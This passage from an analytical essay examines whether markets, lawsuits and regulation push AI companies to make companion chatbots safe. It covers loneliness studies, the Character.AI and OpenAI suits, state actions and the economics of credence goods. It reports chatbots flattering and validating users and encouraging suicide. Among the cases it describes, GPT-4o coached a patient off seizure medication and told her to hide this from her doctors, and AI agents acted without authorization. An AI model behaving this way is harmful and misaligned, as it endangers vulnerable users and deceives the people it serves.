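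Another study found, however, that texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot every day, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Chatbot use in such research is also modest. In the week-long data that De Freitas and colleagues reuse, participants talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, less than a fifth of Character.AI's average. A trial with a time limit can show that a companion comforts people without showing how it affects those who never want to stop.

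Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It covered 981 people and more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

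Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. These findings don't fit the simple view that talking about feelings creates attachment and asking for practical help is safe.

The result that drew most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whatever kind of conversation they had. But the trial let participants choose how much to use the chatbot, so these links are only correlations. Its preregistered questions, set out in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concerned the voice and the type of task.

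Heavy chatbot use and loneliness can be linked even if the chatbot harms nobody. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 users are lonely before they start, and using the chatbot doesn't change that. Half of the lonely users become heavy users, but only a tenth of the others do. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 light users. Heavy users are therefore more than four times as likely to be lonely.

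There is a hint of this in the trial. People with stronger tendencies toward emotional attachment tended to end up lonelier, and they had those tendencies before they opened the app. Both explanations can be true if lonely people turn to the chatbot and then see less of their friends.

Research from 2026 suggests that companion chatbots help some users and harm others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being and that reduced contact with other people accounts for the link, though this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that companions brought relief to isolated users, while heavy and emotionally dependent users lost human contact and became lonelier, especially if they had little support to begin with. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based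 on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, reports that the same system intensified whatever emotional state the user already had. Interviews with 30 volunteers cannot establish how common each outcome is, but an average across many such users would hide both the people the system helped and those it hurt.

The clearest causal evidence is still the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which flattering chatbots left people slightly less satisfied with their human interactions. The evidence doesn't show that companions make most of their users lonely, and a week of 15-minute chats is too little to show that they are harmless.

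Whether loneliness leads to heavy use or heavy use leads to loneliness matters less for the seller's incentives than for the user's health. If lonely people are the heaviest users for any reason, the app's most engaged customers are vulnerable people. A customer whose companion helped her make friends would probably use it less afterward.

### Whether customers left

Character.AI appears to have lost users because it banned minors, not because of the harm. It had about 20 million monthly users before the ban and roughly 12 million active users when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. That is a 40% drop if the two counts measure the same thing, which they may not. Most of its users had belonged to Generation Z or were younger.

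Users who stayed had other complaints. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a revolt on Reddit against advertisements, usage limits, fewer models and "frustrating guardrails". Users were protesting changes that made the product cheaper to run and, in part, changes that made it safer.

The bankruptcy cannot settle the question either, because a harmless product with Character.AI's computing costs would have failed too. In its filings, the company blamed its legal costs among other things, but acknowledged that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). In the first eight months of 2026, it spent about $7 million a month on computing alone, more than its revenue in its best month.

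ChatGPT is a better test because it kept growing. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Yet monthly US users of the ChatGPT app rose 87% in a year, according to Similarweb data in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Grok's monthly users rose 117%, despite the scandal over its sexualized images.

Among the seven largest chatbot apps, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from almost 52% to 38.7% in the six months to March 2026, while Claude's rose to 10%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Some of those people may have left over safety, but their reasons can't be determined from download counts, and ChatGPT's share had been shrinking for four months in a market where almost every app was gaining users. To support the premise that harm loses customers, one would need to find that people who had heard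 about the lawsuits switched more often than people who had not.

### What came before each change for minors

Companies did change their products for teenagers. The order of events suggests why.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI acts to block sexual conversations with minors | A mother's lawsuit over her son's death, filed the same day |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces a teenage version of ChatGPT and parental controls | The Raine lawsuit in August and a federal inquiry |
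| October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors | Several lawsuits, regulators' questions and the same federal inquiry |
| December 2025 | OpenAI tightens its rules for users aged 13 to 17 | A letter to technology companies from 42 attorneys general |
| January 2026 | Meta begins cutting off teenagers from its AI characters | Press reports on leaked rules that had allowed "sensual" chats with minors |
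| August 2026 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT for Teens | A year of lawsuits and official scrutiny |

None of the accounts of these changes mentions falling user numbers as the reason. In every case lawyers, officials or journalists got there first.

Character.AI took its first safety step on the day Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The timing makes it very unlikely that customers prompted the step. It also did not go far enough, since Futurism's reporters soon found characters devoted to suicide, one of which discouraged them from calling a crisis line. Harrison Dupré (2026) calls the company's approach "deeply reactive" in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. The company's record counts against the repair premise.

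Character.AI went much further on October 29, 2025, when it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and it ended such chat for them by November 25. The company's statement cited regulators' questions, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was then examining how seven companies' chatbots affected children, and California had enacted a law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier.

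With the ban, Character.AI gave up a young audience that eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* describes as attractive to advertisers, at a time when the company was losing millions of dollars a month. It evidently judged that keeping those customers had become riskier than losing them. Legal exposure therefore gave the company a commercial incentive to act against those customers' wishes.

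Some of the banned customers had a reasonable complaint. Researchers spent more than eight months in Character.AI's online community and analyzed 2,236 posts by teenagers. They found that many of the teenagers used the characters to invent stories, calm themselves before a test or extend the worlds of favorite books. One had written a three-book saga with them. Minors kept access to a guided story feature, which the campaign group ParentsTogether criticized because some of its stories acted out disturbing material.

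The chatbots stayed the same for adults. A lawyer for several of the families pointed out to Nolan that the design features that encourage dependence remained, for adults as well as children. OpenAI similarly set different rules for users under 18 and adults. In autumn 2025, while it was strengthening protections for distressed users, it confirmed that it would let adults generate erotic content, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*.

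OpenAI trained GPT-5 against flattery before the Raine family sued, but its measures for teenagers came after the lawsuit. Within weeks, it announced a teenage version of ChatGPT and parental controls (HealthDay, *OpenAI Launches Teen-Safe ChatGPT With Parental Controls*, 2025). Its December rules barred romantic roleplay with minors and required the models to put safety ahead of a teenager's autonomy.

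OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, with study tools, alerts that warn parents of dangerous conversations, and changes meant to make the chatbot less like a friend. These features could appeal to parents, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer them. On October 6, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk".

The institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its researchers explicitly raised suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents. No parent received an alert in sessions of up to an hour, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). Wider testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with longer histories. ChatGPT also failed to point users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where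 testers thought it should have.

Some results had worsened since the launch, according to Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?*. Leong's (2026) *ChatGPT For Teens Deemed Unacceptable Risk In New AI Safety Audit* reports that the chatbot still played a fellow teenager in casual conversation and sometimes promised to keep secrets. It refused explicit sexual roleplay. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, according to the Associated Press, as cited in Khaama Press' *ChatGPT for Teens Rated “Unacceptable Risk” by Watchdog*. That funding would more likely have softened the rating than hardened it.

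OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that alerts begin only after parent and teenage accounts have been linked for three hours, so many of the tests were run too early. The institute replied that this was true of some accounts but not all, and stood by its rating. Even if OpenAI is right, parents who link accounts because they are already worried will get no alerts for the first three hours.

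## Lawsuits and what harm costs the seller in court

ChatGPT kept gaining users after the Raine family sued OpenAI, so customers alone did not make the harm expensive. Courts still could. A company that cares only about profit will remove a harmful feature if

h × q × D > G

Here h is the chance that the feature seriously harms a given user in a year, q is the chance that a harmed user sues and wins, D is the damages, and G is what the feature earns per user in a year.

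Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature makes a chatbot harder to stop using and earns 50 cents a year from each of 100 million users, or $50 million. It seriously harms one user in a million, which is 100 people. If 5% of them sue and win $6 million each, the company pays $30 million and keeps the feature because it still makes a profit. If $6 million is a fair measure of each loss, the feature does $600 million of harm, twelve times what it earns. The company would drop it only if more than about 8% of the victims sued and won.

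Legal fees add to the company's costs even when it wins. A jury can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. In this example, where 95% of victims collect nothing, awards of twenty times the loss would make the company's total payout equal the total harm. Delay helps the company, because at 10% interest a payment due in five years costs it only 62% as much as the same payment today.

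### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which now employs both founders. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that the company had failed to stop her son from forming a relationship with a chatbot that drew him away from his family, and had not responded adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm.

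Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output is speech, which users have a right to receive under the US First Amendment. If courts accepted that argument, almost nobody could win damages for what a chatbot wrote, and q would be close to zero. In May 2025 Judge Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let the company invoke its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

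The company's liability also depended on whether a chatbot is a product. The maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was not careless, but that rule does not cover services. National Law Review interprets the ruling to mean that the chatbot was a product, because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defense side's view, says the question remained open. Both agree that Garcia could proceed with her claims. Judges assume at this stage that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

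Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the judge found sufficient allegations that Google had helped Character.AI significantly and knew of the dangers. This mattered for the damages because Google has plenty of money, while Character.AI was spending more on computing than it earned and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A rich partner makes a small company a better target for lawsuits, and a partner that knows this has a reason to ask about safety before helping.

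In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that Character.AI and Google did not admit liability. The terms are secret, so competitors learn little about what a death might cost them. The plaintiffs' lawyers know the amount and can use it when they negotiate with the next company.

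### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court in August 2025. Their seven claims include wrongful death, negligence, product liability and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT went from helping with their son's homework to being his "suicide coach", according to Courthouse News. They say ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam said. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they are relying on an established test of whether a product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

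OpenAI denies that it caused the death and blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. A suicide usually has several causes, so it is hard for any family to prove that a company is responsible. But families suing over a chatbot have an advantage over most plaintiffs, because the company's records may contain everything the user and the chatbot wrote to each other.

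In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). If documents show that the company knew of the danger, juries may award punitive damages as well as compensation.

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 cases together as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or proceeding 5431. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes the request from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who blame design features including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy that affirms the user's emotions, and a tendency to prolong conversations. The lawyers argue that preparing each case separately would be wasteful because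 the cases involve the same product and the same expected defenses. Sharing documents and expert witnesses makes each case cheaper to bring, so more people who were harmed can afford to sue.

OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines and another plaintiff opposed it. One plausible reason for the Raines' opposition is that they had sued first and had the most to lose by waiting, since Murphy froze the cases until another judge took over. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on December 1 that the families were still in court to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. OpenAI had by then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so a judgment against it would come too late to change that model, though it could affect how companies design future models.

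Most of the people in these cases were adults. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the original consolidation request covered eight cases, five of them about the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. AI companies' separate products and rules for teenagers would have covered only two of the five.

Families are still filing lawsuits. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model.

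Wan's parents point out that OpenAI's published rules for model behavior forbid reproducing copyrighted text even if the user asks, while the guidance against giving regulated medical advice carries less authority. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to for medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The deterrence condition may explain the difference. Copyright owners are often companies with lawyers, and they can prove copying by laying two texts side by side, so q is high. A patient's family has to prove what a conversation did to her. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that refusing to reproduce a novel takes little away from users, while refusing to discuss medication would deprive many people of useful help. OpenAI says more than 300 million people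 ask ChatGPT about health every week.

Many lesser harms will never reach a court. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had designed its product to be addictive, holding that state law required a physical injury. Under such a rule, people who became slightly less satisfied with their friends during the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues would have no claim, and most of them would not sue even if they could. For harm of this kind, q is practically zero, however many people it affects.

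### Victims who were not users

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the second suit as a duplicate. He refused in April 2026 because the chatbot might have encouraged violence against others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) adds that the defendants include investors in OpenAI. If investors can be held liable, they would have their own reason to ask about safety.

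OpenAI faces a larger group of claims over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people, six of them at a school. Michigan Public (2026) reported the first seven suits in April, and by November there were 41. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded the case did not meet its threshold for doing so.

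On November 18 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product, and that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. One plaintiff had invoked California psychotherapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports the company's reply that it is not a therapist. The judge set a hearing for December 17 on moving the litigation to British Columbia.

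A ruling for the Tumbler Ridge families might lead companies to report threats sooner, but it might also lead them to monitor accounts less closely, since OpenAI would have had nothing to report if it had not monitored the account.

OpenAI makes similar arguments in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told the court in October that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked again for dismissal in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

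### The states sue

State attorneys general warned AI companies well before suing. In August 2025, California's attorney general and 44 others wrote to 12 companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. They wrote that the companies owed legal duties to children as consumers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. These eight states share outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, but each sued in its own courts.

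According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising a product as safe when it knew the product was harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and support for delusions. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement, and accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

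Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17 and asked for at least $2.035 billion. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT is for children, selling it without disclosing serious safety problems, and using unfair tactics to market it to minors. It also claims negligence, unjust profit and public nuisance, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that no specific incident in Oregon prompted the suit.

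A state that sues over misleading advertising does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, so it avoids the main difficulty the families face. Oregon's attorney general is seeking $2.035 billion from OpenAI, a sum based on the number of minors in the state who use ChatGPT or can reach it, according to Infobae's *Oregón demanda a OpenAI por USD 2.035 millones* (2026). Oregon has about one-eightieth of the US population, so the same amount per resident nationwide would be roughly $160 billion. Courts seldom award the full amount sought, but even a small fraction of it would exceed what individual families are likely to win.

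When a penalty depends on how many children can reach a chatbot, a company can reduce it by keeping children out, as Character.AI did, but not by making the chatbot safer. If the claim is about advertising, the company can easily comply by promising less. The eight states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which might discourage competitors from making similar pledges. More honest advertising would at least help parents judge the product. Oregon is also asking the court to order protections that work, which would require changes to the product itself.

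In its response to Oregon, OpenAI said it wants rules for "the entire AI industry and not just one company". It has a commercial reason to say so, because a lawsuit against one seller gives its competitors an advantage. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. But OpenAI's competitor Google also faces a suit in California, over suicide-related AI chats on a school computer, according to Hindustan Times.

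California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the unauthorized actions of its AI agents. The state wants the company to give up any profits from the practices it calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away the profit is not enough to deter a company unless it is certain to lose. If its chance of losing is 30%, it can still expect to keep 70% of the profit on average. To make the practice unprofitable, the court would have to add a penalty F such that

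q × (G + F) > G, or F > G × (1 − q)/q

With q = 0.3, the penalty would have to be at least 2.3 times the profit. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California also seeks $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalty would therefore depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The nearest precedent for how a jury might view these claims comes from social media. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman for the harm Instagram and YouTube did to her mental health when she was a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds. They followed earlier court rulings that Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post but not necessarily for their own design choices.

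Section 230 may protect AI companies even less than social media companies, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model rather than another user. According to National Law Review, the defense is very unlikely to succeed. But free speech defenses may be harder for plaintiffs to overcome in chatbot cases, because the complaint against a flattering chatbot is mostly about what it says, whereas a company can change an endless feed without changing what anyone says.

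An opinion piece in The Nation that welcomes the verdict compares the $6 million with Meta's profit of roughly $165 million a day in 2025. The table extends the comparison.

| Payment | Amount | Time Meta needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| The March 2026 verdict | $6 million | 52 minutes |
| Settlement with Meta listed by Oregon | $125 million | 18 hours |
| 1,000 verdicts of the same size | $6 billion | 36 days |
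| 10,000 verdicts of the same size | $60 billion | 1 year |

Meta's burden from the verdict is smaller still, since YouTube was also liable. But deterrence depends on how the total of all expected payments compares with the profit from the harmful feature alone, so comparing a single verdict with a company's whole profit makes deterrence look harder than it is. If autoplay and endless feeds brought in 5% of Meta's profit, or about $3 billion a year, 500 such verdicts a year would cancel out the gain. Thousands of plaintiffs are waiting, and when a judge sent the first cases to juries, Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reported that the companies could face billions of dollars in damages.

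Once a jury has accepted the first claim, lawyers who take cases for a share of the winnings are also more willing to invest in similar ones, and defendants have a better idea of what a settlement is worth. An appeals court could undo both effects by overturning the verdict.

Bernard and Hendrix call Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general a landmark and think it may have encouraged the states to go after OpenAI, a connection that Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* also makes. Oregon's attorney general lists a $125 million settlement with Meta that limits how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, blocks overnight access and stops notifications during school hours.

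These limits probably matter more to Meta than the money, because they reduce the use that earns its profit. They directly reduce G in the deterrence condition, so they work even if q is small. They would have made sense to a parent years earlier, but Meta had no commercial reason to introduce them while its competitors' apps stayed available all night.

### Inquiries and laws on companion chatbots

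Regulators can act before anyone proves harm. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders imposed no fines, but the companies' answers could support a later case.

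California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A company must make clear that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. It must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on suicidal thoughts and disclosure, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

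The California law also lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and recover legal fees. Under general law, hardly anyone would sue over a $50 loss, but at least $1,000 plus legal fees makes a suit worthwhile. The law therefore raises both q and D for small but common harms. The user still has to show an injury, and the law covers only specific duties such as reminders, so a company could comply and still sell a chatbot that tells its users they are always right.

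### Whether liability is part of the market

On one view, a company that makes its chatbot safer to avoid paying damages is responding to a commercial incentive, because markets depend on courts. A software firm, for example, pays for its coding assistant partly because a judge would enforce the contract, and people still regard that payment as part of the market.

On the opposite view, a seller that denies owing anything and pays only because a court orders it to is not responding to its customers. LeCun predicted that people would not want dangerous machines, and Belfield predicted that a model would have to be safe to sell. Neither prediction comes true if people buy a dangerous machine and a jury later makes the seller compensate a few of them.

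Both views are reasonable, but the market thesis rules out only regulation written for AI. Negligence law, product liability and the ban on misleading advertising apply to every seller, so the families' suits and most of the states' claims count as market incentives. California's companion chatbot law does not, because it was written for AI.

This makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful as an argument for leaving AI companies alone. The thesis now depends on courts applying the general law to chatbots. OpenAI is asking courts to hold that ChatGPT is not a product and that the First Amendment protects its conversations. If the company wins on both points, much of the incentive the thesis relies on will disappear.

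Whether the six changes for minors described in the previous section support the premise that harm costs the seller depends on which costs count. If only lost customers count, the premise explains none of the changes and has failed for consumer chatbots. If general law and bad press also count, it helps explain all six, though California's new law also contributed to Character.AI's ban. On that broader view, the premise's record is mixed, because companies acted to protect teenagers but left much of the same design in place for adults.

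The claim that lawsuits make harm expensive for the seller has not been properly tested for adult users. The terms of the Character.AI settlements are secret, and the coordinated cases against OpenAI were still pending in December 2026. A large award to the family of one of the adults would be the first good evidence that flattering a vulnerable adult can cost a company more than it earns from doing so.

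## Whether buyers can judge reliability, and where they paid for it

Buyers who can tell a reliable system from one that only seems reliable need courts less, because they can refuse the bad system or stop paying for it once it fails them. The judgment premise assumes that AI buyers can tell the difference, and some of them can.

### What buyers can find out, and when

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses clothes to illustrate search goods, which buyers can inspect before buying, and wine to illustrate experience goods, which they can judge only afterwards. Buyers of credence goods, such as car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city, may be unable to judge quality even then. A taxi passenger knows that he has arrived but not whether the driver took a detour.

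A coding assistant is mostly an experience good, because the programmer runs the program and sees whether it works. A large customer can also try several assistants on its own past tasks before signing a contract, which brings the product closer to a search good. The effect on a whole project is harder to see. In early 2025 the research organization METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower with them. METR has since seen signs that newer tools do save time, but the experiment shows that skilled users can misjudge whether a tool helps them.

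AI search engines usually include links with their answers, so readers can check an answer in a minute or two, but few do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. For a reader who never checks, a search answer is close to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

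Medical and emotional advice are credence goods even for careful people. Emotional advice also gives the user a misleading signal of its quality. The man who walked out of his brother's wedding feels better as soon as the chatbot takes his side, and he may treat that relief as evidence that the advice was good.

Dulleck and colleagues describe three ways an expert seller can exploit a customer who knows less. A mechanic can replace working parts, do too little and leave the car broken, or charge for a filter he never changed. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

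Charging for an AI agent by the amount of computing it uses creates similar opportunities. Anthropic's revenue comes largely from this kind of billing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, which summarizes the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. A customer who gets working code after an agent has taken forty steps seldom knows whether ten would have been enough. The waste can be unintentional, because a seller that bills this way has less reason to look into whether its agents are slightly wasteful.

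Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the assistants on sale are reliable, each worth 100 to a buyer and costing 80 to provide, and the other half are unreliable, worth 40 and costing 20. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 70. Sellers of reliable assistants would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realize that only unreliable assistants remain, they will pay no more than 40. Many buyers would have paid 90 for a reliable assistant, enough for its seller to make a profit, but the seller couldn't prove it was reliable.

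### When a reputation is worth protecting

An AI company, unlike the seller of a used car, hopes to sell to the same customers for years. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask whether the hope of repeat sales can keep a seller honest when no court enforces its promises and its managers care only about money. In their model, a company can promise high quality, deliver low quality and keep the money it saves, but its customers will then leave. It stays honest only if the future profit it would lose is worth more than what it gains by cheating.

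In their model every buyer learns of the cheating at once. Buyers of AI often don't, so the condition needs a chance of detection. Four numbers matter:

- m is the yearly profit on a customer who gets what the company promised.
- s is what the company saves in a year by secretly supplying something worse.
- r is the interest rate.
- d is the chance that buyers find out within the year.

A profit of m every year is worth m/r today. Cheating for one year gains s and, with probability d, loses all of that future profit. Honesty therefore pays if

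d × m/r ≥ s, or d × m ≥ r × s

With m = 2, s = 5 and r = 10%, the future profit is worth 20, so buyers must have at least a 25% chance of finding out. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Situation | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% |
| Competition halves the profit per customer | 50% |
| Profit grows by 5% a year | 12.5% |
| The company has a 30% chance of closing each year | Over 100%, so nothing keeps it honest |

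The second row is a problem for the market thesis, which expects ordinary competition to make AI safe. If competition drives the price down to cost, the margin m is zero and a company with no scruples always cheats, because it has no future profit to lose by damaging its reputation. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers must pay more than the competitive price to get quality they can rely on. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewelers earned high wages because people trusted them with precious metals.

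Companies that otherwise look alike differ in the last two rows. A seller has a lot to lose if its sales are growing fast, or if it has spent billions on a model and a brand it couldn't resell. Character.AI, which spent more on computing than it earned, had little future profit to lose by damaging its reputation.

Klein and Leffler add that the premium must be even higher if people forget about the cheating or if new customers who haven't heard about it keep arriving. Both are likely in a market growing as fast as the one for chatbots. Buyers must also know whose product failed them, or the whole industry's reputation suffers instead of that of the company responsible. Travelers who get bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot rarely know which company trained the model behind it. The agency does know, so bad advice can hurt the model maker's reputation only if the agency notices it.

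If users find out about poor medical advice only 2% of the time, the profit per customer has to be 25 instead of 2 for honesty to be profitable.

### A laboratory market with hidden quality

Dulleck and colleagues tested what restrains sellers of credence goods by having 936 people play buyers and sellers. Each buyer had either a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. The seller learned which it was, chose a cheap or an expensive treatment, and charged one of two prices posted in advance. The game builds on a model from Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006).

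In an invented example of the temptation to undertreat, a cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and cures only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both minor and major problems. The two kinds of problem are equally common. A seller who charges 8 and always gives the right treatment earns 4 on average. A seller who charges 8 and always gives the cheap treatment earns 6, but half the buyers pay 8 and are not cured.

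The researchers then tested all 16 combinations of four conditions, each either on or off. Under liability, the seller had to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so the seller couldn't bill for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. Reputation let buyers recognize a seller they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among several sellers.

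Theory predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market work well. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, verifiability made a small one at best, and reputation did little. Competition lowered prices and brought as many people as possible into the market, but without liability, sellers still often gave buyers too little, so the market as a whole worked no better.

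By contrast, in earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, reputation improved the market and competition improved it further. Together, the two sets of results suggest that customers can discipline the seller of a coding assistant, but that someone must be able to hold the seller of a health-advice chatbot responsible for the outcome. The players were people in a laboratory, and each buyer knew only how a seller had treated him. Public reviews would tell buyers more, although in the experiments on experience goods it made no difference whether buyers saw everyone's history or only their own.

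*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market where customers lack the expertise to judge the service before or after buying it, and finds that no equilibrium is free of fraud.

### What business customers paid for

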